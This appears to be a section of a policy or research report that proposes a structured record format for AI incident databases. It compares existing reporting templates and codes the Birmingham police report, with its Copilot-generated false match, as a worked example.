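*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form, which has 29 questions chosen from 88 candidates in four sources, including AIID. Seven of the 29 are compulsory. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET brief, lists the information that a reporting law should require. Sidhu and colleagues drafted a form that a reporter can submit in initial, follow-up and final versions. These three are meant for people who report an incident, whereas Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry for coders who work from public sources.

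### The proposed fields

| Field | What it holds | Needed at once? | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and source | How the incident came to light, who reported it, and how the record entered the database | Yes | Kumar and colleagues; the VERIS Community Database |
| Dates | When the incident began, when someone noticed it and when it entered the database, each marked known, estimated or unknown | Yes | Sidhu and colleagues |
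| Unit and links | Whether the record counts an event, a campaign, a flaw or a victim, and which other records are related | Yes | Kumar and colleagues |
| Role of each AI system | Tool, target or source of the harm, with more than one allowed | Yes | Kumar and colleagues; VERIS |
| Unintended behaviour | Whether each AI system did something its developer or operator did not intend | Yes | The definition of failure |
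| Intent of each actor | Whether the person meant to cause harm and, separately, whether they broke a rule and which one | Yes | VERIS; the 2017 health breach questionnaire |
| First known event | The earliest step that the evidence shows | No | VERIS |
| Contributing factors | Every known condition that made the incident possible, likelier or worse, including management and oversight | No | Dixon and Frase; Ezell and colleagues |
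| Evidence and confidence | For each factor, the passage that supports it, who said so, and whether the factor is known or potential | No | The GMF taxonomy |
| Coding history | Who coded the record, with which version of the codebook, and the date of every revision | Yes | Kumar and colleagues |

The seven fields marked "yes" are compulsory. The database's staff would fill in two of them, the unit and the coding history, and the person reporting the incident would fill in the other five. A full record would also need the type and severity of the harm and the people affected, which the OECD's form and CSET's list already cover well.

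The discovery field matters even inside a single company. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. If a company improves its monitors, it will record more incidents of the kinds that monitors can detect.

An incident record should also define its dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

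Every field also needs separate values for "unknown", "other" and "not applicable". It would also help to have "withheld", for when somebody knows the answer and won't publish it, and "not yet examined", for when no coder has looked. Verizon publishes software for VERIS that fills gaps with "unknown" so that a record passes validation. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the coder searched and found nothing or never searched.

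### Deriving failure and misuse

Under this design, coders never choose between "failure" and "misuse". They record roles, behaviour and intent, and a program works out the labels by a fixed rule:

1. An incident is **misuse** if someone used an AI system as a tool and meant to cause harm.
2. It is an **attack on an AI system** if someone manipulated or broke into one.
3. It is a **failure** if an AI system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and the incident is neither misuse nor an attack.
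4. A label is **undetermined** if a missing answer could change it.

| Did someone use AI to cause harm? | Did someone manipulate or break into it? | Did it do something unintended? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Misuse |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Attack |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Misuse and attack |
| No | No | Yes | Failure |
| No | No | No | None of the three |
| Unknown | No | Yes | Misuse or failure |

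The rule sensibly classifies cases that were awkward before, such as the Nanjing face-swapping fraud (both misuse and an attack) and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests (failures). "None of the three" covers harm from a system that worked as planned, for example when a hospital scheduling program follows its instructions and leaves some patients waiting too long.

In a mixed case, a person intends harm and a safeguard also fails. Suppose a fraudster uploads a recording of a student to a voice-cloning service. The service is supposed to reject recordings of anyone but the account holder, but its check accepts this one. The fraudster then phones the student's grandmother and asks for money using the cloned voice. Under the rule, this incident is misuse, and the failed check is a contributing factor. An analyst can count it among both misuse incidents and incidents with a failed safeguard. If the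 fraudster had altered the recording to fool the check, the incident would be labeled both misuse and attack.

The OECD's form can partly capture this. Perset and colleagues let reporters tick several links between an AI system and an incident, so someone could tick "failure to act" for the check and "overreliance and intentional misuse" for the fraud. But the second option also covers a doctor who accepts an AI tool's wrong diagnosis. Unless the reporter explains the choice in the text field, an analyst can't tell whether the incident involved misuse or overreliance.

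Deriving the labels also makes definitions easier to change. If a database's editors later decide that a broken safeguard should count as a failure even when a criminal exploited it, they can change the rule and relabel every year's records at once.

Coders can still disagree about the answers. A correct "failure" label depends on getting all three questions right. If a coder gets each one right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will be right for only 73% of incidents. Researchers should measure agreement on each question as well as on the final label.

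Published shares should come with a range that allows for the undetermined cases, as with breaches whose cause is unknown.

### A worked record: the Birmingham police report

In November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, without Maccabi fans in the stadium. On 16 October the city council's safety advisory group, which advises on public events, had recommended giving them no tickets, as West Midlands Police had asked. The police then wrote a report for the group's 24 October meeting, mentioning a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

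On 23 November, *The Sunday Times* raised doubts about the police report after obtaining a copy and speaking to Dutch police, who had handled violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The chief inspector of constabulary gave a fuller account in January. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) reports that an interviewee told his inspectors that the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In August the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people, including the former chief constable.

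Here is how the record would have changed. The coders and codebook numbers are placeholders.

| Field | 23 November 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Newspaper with a copy of the police report | Police inspectorate, with about 200 documents and 20 interviews | Police watchdog, with more than 600 pieces of evidence |
| Unit and links | One police report, linked to the exclusion of fans | No change | No change |
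| Role of the AI system | Unknown | Source of the harm (known) | No change |
| Unintended behaviour | Unknown | Copilot produced a match that never took place (known) | No change |
| Intent to use AI for harm, or an attack on it | Unknown | No sign of either | No change |
| Rule-breaking | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, with five people under investigation |
| First known event | Police report for the meeting of 24 October | Copilot search, date unknown | No change |
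| Contributing factors | Unknown | Police did not validate all the intelligence (known); confirmation bias (potential) | Also, a staff member allegedly did nothing to keep the false information out (potential) |
| Did the AI error contribute to the exclusion? | Unknown | Potentially | Potentially, with conflicting official accounts |
| Coding history | Coder A, codebook 1.0 | Coder B, codebook 1.0 | Coder A, codebook 1.1 |
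| Derived label | Undetermined | Failure | Failure |

In November, an AI incident database would have had little reason to open a record. As Cooke describes it, the newspaper's article was about what the Dutch police had said and didn't mention AI. Editors could at most have kept the story as a lead. Kumar and colleagues had 52 leads that they couldn't support with a retrievable source, and they excluded them all from their statistics.

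A revision in early January could have made the record worse. The chief constable had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. According to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*, he had blamed a single Google search before admitting that Copilot was used. A coder who relied on the denial would have changed "unknown" to "no AI involved" and perhaps closed the record. An evidence field would at least have shown later readers that the answer came from the organisation under scrutiny.

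The hardest question is what the AI error caused. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats the false information as a cause of the fans' exclusion. But the advisory group gave its advice eight days before the meeting for which the police wrote the report, and Cooke found that the police briefing on the day of that advice did not contain the report's inaccuracies.

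The error could still have mattered. Cooke believes the police commanders had the inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation, and the group's chair intended to use the written report to make a completely new decision. The IOPC says the 24 October briefing underpinned the exclusion. The right entry is therefore "potentially", with both official accounts attached.

AI was also only a small part of the report's problems. Cooke lists eight inaccurate or unsupported statements and attributes one of them to Copilot. One of the other seven was that Maccabi fans in Amsterdam had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Without Copilot, the report would still have exaggerated the danger from the fans. The label "failure" correctly describes what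 the AI system did, but an analyst who wants to know why the police gave bad advice would learn more from the contributing factors.

### What the existing templates already ask

| Proposed field | Perset and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and source | Partly: who submitted it, with supporting material | Partly: who reported it | Yes | Partly: who reported it |
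| Dates | Optional, first occurrence only | Yes, with uncertainty | Partly: mainly the disclosure date | Start and end |
| Unit and links | No | Partly: links reports on the same incident | Unit and merging rules | No |
| Role of each AI system | Partly: no option for a target | Partly: main or secondary contributor | Mostly | No |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly: malfunction falls under "direct cause" | Free text | Partly: failures without an attacker | Partly: malfunctions |
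| Intent of each actor | Partly: shares a box with overreliance | No | Partly: whether there was an adversary | Partly: user misuse and abuse |
| First known event | Date only | Date only | Yes, as the initial route | Date only |
| Contributing factors | Yes | Yes | Mostly technical ones | Yes |
| Evidence and confidence for each factor | No, only for the incident | No, only for dates and amounts | No, only for the record | No |
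| "Unknown" apart from "other" | No | Partly | Yes | Left to regulators |
| Coding history | No | Partly: dated follow-ups | Partly: versioned codes | No |

Some of the gaps reflect what the forms are for. A member of the public who reports an incident has no codebook, so asking them for a codebook version would make little sense. Sidhu and colleagues want reports in a machine-readable format so that researchers can add more detailed codes later.

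Other gaps are harder to justify. Perset and colleagues make the title, description, submitter, supporting material, severity, type of harm and link to the AI system compulsory, but not the date. A report could therefore be complete but lack the date analysts need to chart incidents over time. Their compulsory question about how the AI system was involved also has an "other" option but no "unknown", so a reporter who doesn't know has to guess or choose "other" and explain that they don't know.

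The form by Sidhu and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its list of contributing factors includes "unknown" but not "other", so a new kind of cause would have to go into the free text.

An AI incident record should have its own field for intent. Dixon and Frase recommend recording technical factors separately from all others, partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm. That separation is useful for finding remedies, but it doesn't identify intent. Their technical factors include data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts a model's training data, while their other factors include weak governance, which need not be deliberate.

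None of the four templates has fields for evidence and a confidence level for each factor. The GMF taxonomy comes closest, but it covers only technical causes. Recording them is the part of the proposal that takes the most work, because a coder who finds six factors has to find and judge evidence for all six.

### Costs and objections

People may give up on a long form. Dixon and Frase argue that simple taxonomies encourage reporting, and they would give members of the public a shorter version of their own form. The compulsory core is short for the same reason, and the remaining answers can come later. The European Commission's draft form already works in stages. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive root cause.

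Some records will be updated more than others, though. The Birmingham record improved because a newspaper, a parliamentary committee, an inspectorate and a watchdog all pursued the case. Few people would pursue a wrongful traffic fine that way, so famous incidents will have longer lists of contributing factors. Analysts could compare records as they stood six months after entry, but they would miss anything that came later, such as the watchdog's announcement in August.

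Small teams can't code every incident twice, but a second person could code a random sample without seeing the original answers. At AIID's recent pace of about fifty incidents a month, a 10% sample would be five a month, or 60 a year. If the two coders agreed on 85% of those 60, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. This would be enough to reveal serious disagreement, but a category that makes up 5% of incidents would appear only about three times, too few to judge agreement on that category. The team could draw extra cases from rare categories and weight the results, or wait several years to collect enough cases.

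Kumar and colleagues instead had a second reviewer check all 487 records. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues were right not to report an agreement figure. Independently coding a tenth of the records would have taken less work and measured agreement, but it would not have corrected mistakes in the other nine-tenths. A team that has the resources for both checks should do both.

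Companies will also withhold details. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, public sources don't establish whether the safeguards held, and for none do they establish exactly what access the agent had to its tools. Adding such fields to a public form would mostly add more unknowns. Ezell and colleagues suggest including some information in the incident report and having developers keep the rest, such as activity logs, for investigators who ask for it. Confidential fields would similarly let the regulator see the answer while the public sees "withheld".

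Outside researchers would then have to trust the regulator's coding and totals. A company could mark an answer confidential just because it was embarrassing. Detailed logs can also expose users' private information, even with names removed. Nor does confidentiality guarantee an accurate answer. In Birmingham, the chief constable gave inspectors the same wrong answer in an interview that he gave MPs in public, and another interviewee corrected it. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. It would help with cases like this but could take on only a few of them.

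Employees might be more forthcoming if they could report anonymously, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats anonymity as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues' form asks for the reporter's full name and affiliation, which could deter someone who wants to contradict their boss. But voluntary reports are better for discovering causes than for counting them. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using data from its voluntary aviation safety reporting system to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

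Finally, fixed categories age quickly. Kumar and colleagues published their registry in 2026, and 113 of its 487 records already have "other" as the category for how the incident began. They kept the original description of each route, so researchers can reclassify those records when better categories exist. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks for a unique identifier for each category and prefers taxonomies whose owners will maintain them and apply them to new incidents.

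If category definitions have numbered versions, software can do some of the work of updating old records. Verizon publishes scripts that convert VERIS records from one version to the next. A script can rename a category or merge two of them, but it usually can't split one. If a database has a category for voice-cloning scams and its editors later want to separate live calls from recorded messages, somebody has to reread the old reports. The team could instead recode a random sample under both versions, as health statisticians do with death certificates. Recoding works only if the database has kept copies of its sources and the original reports show whether the call was live.
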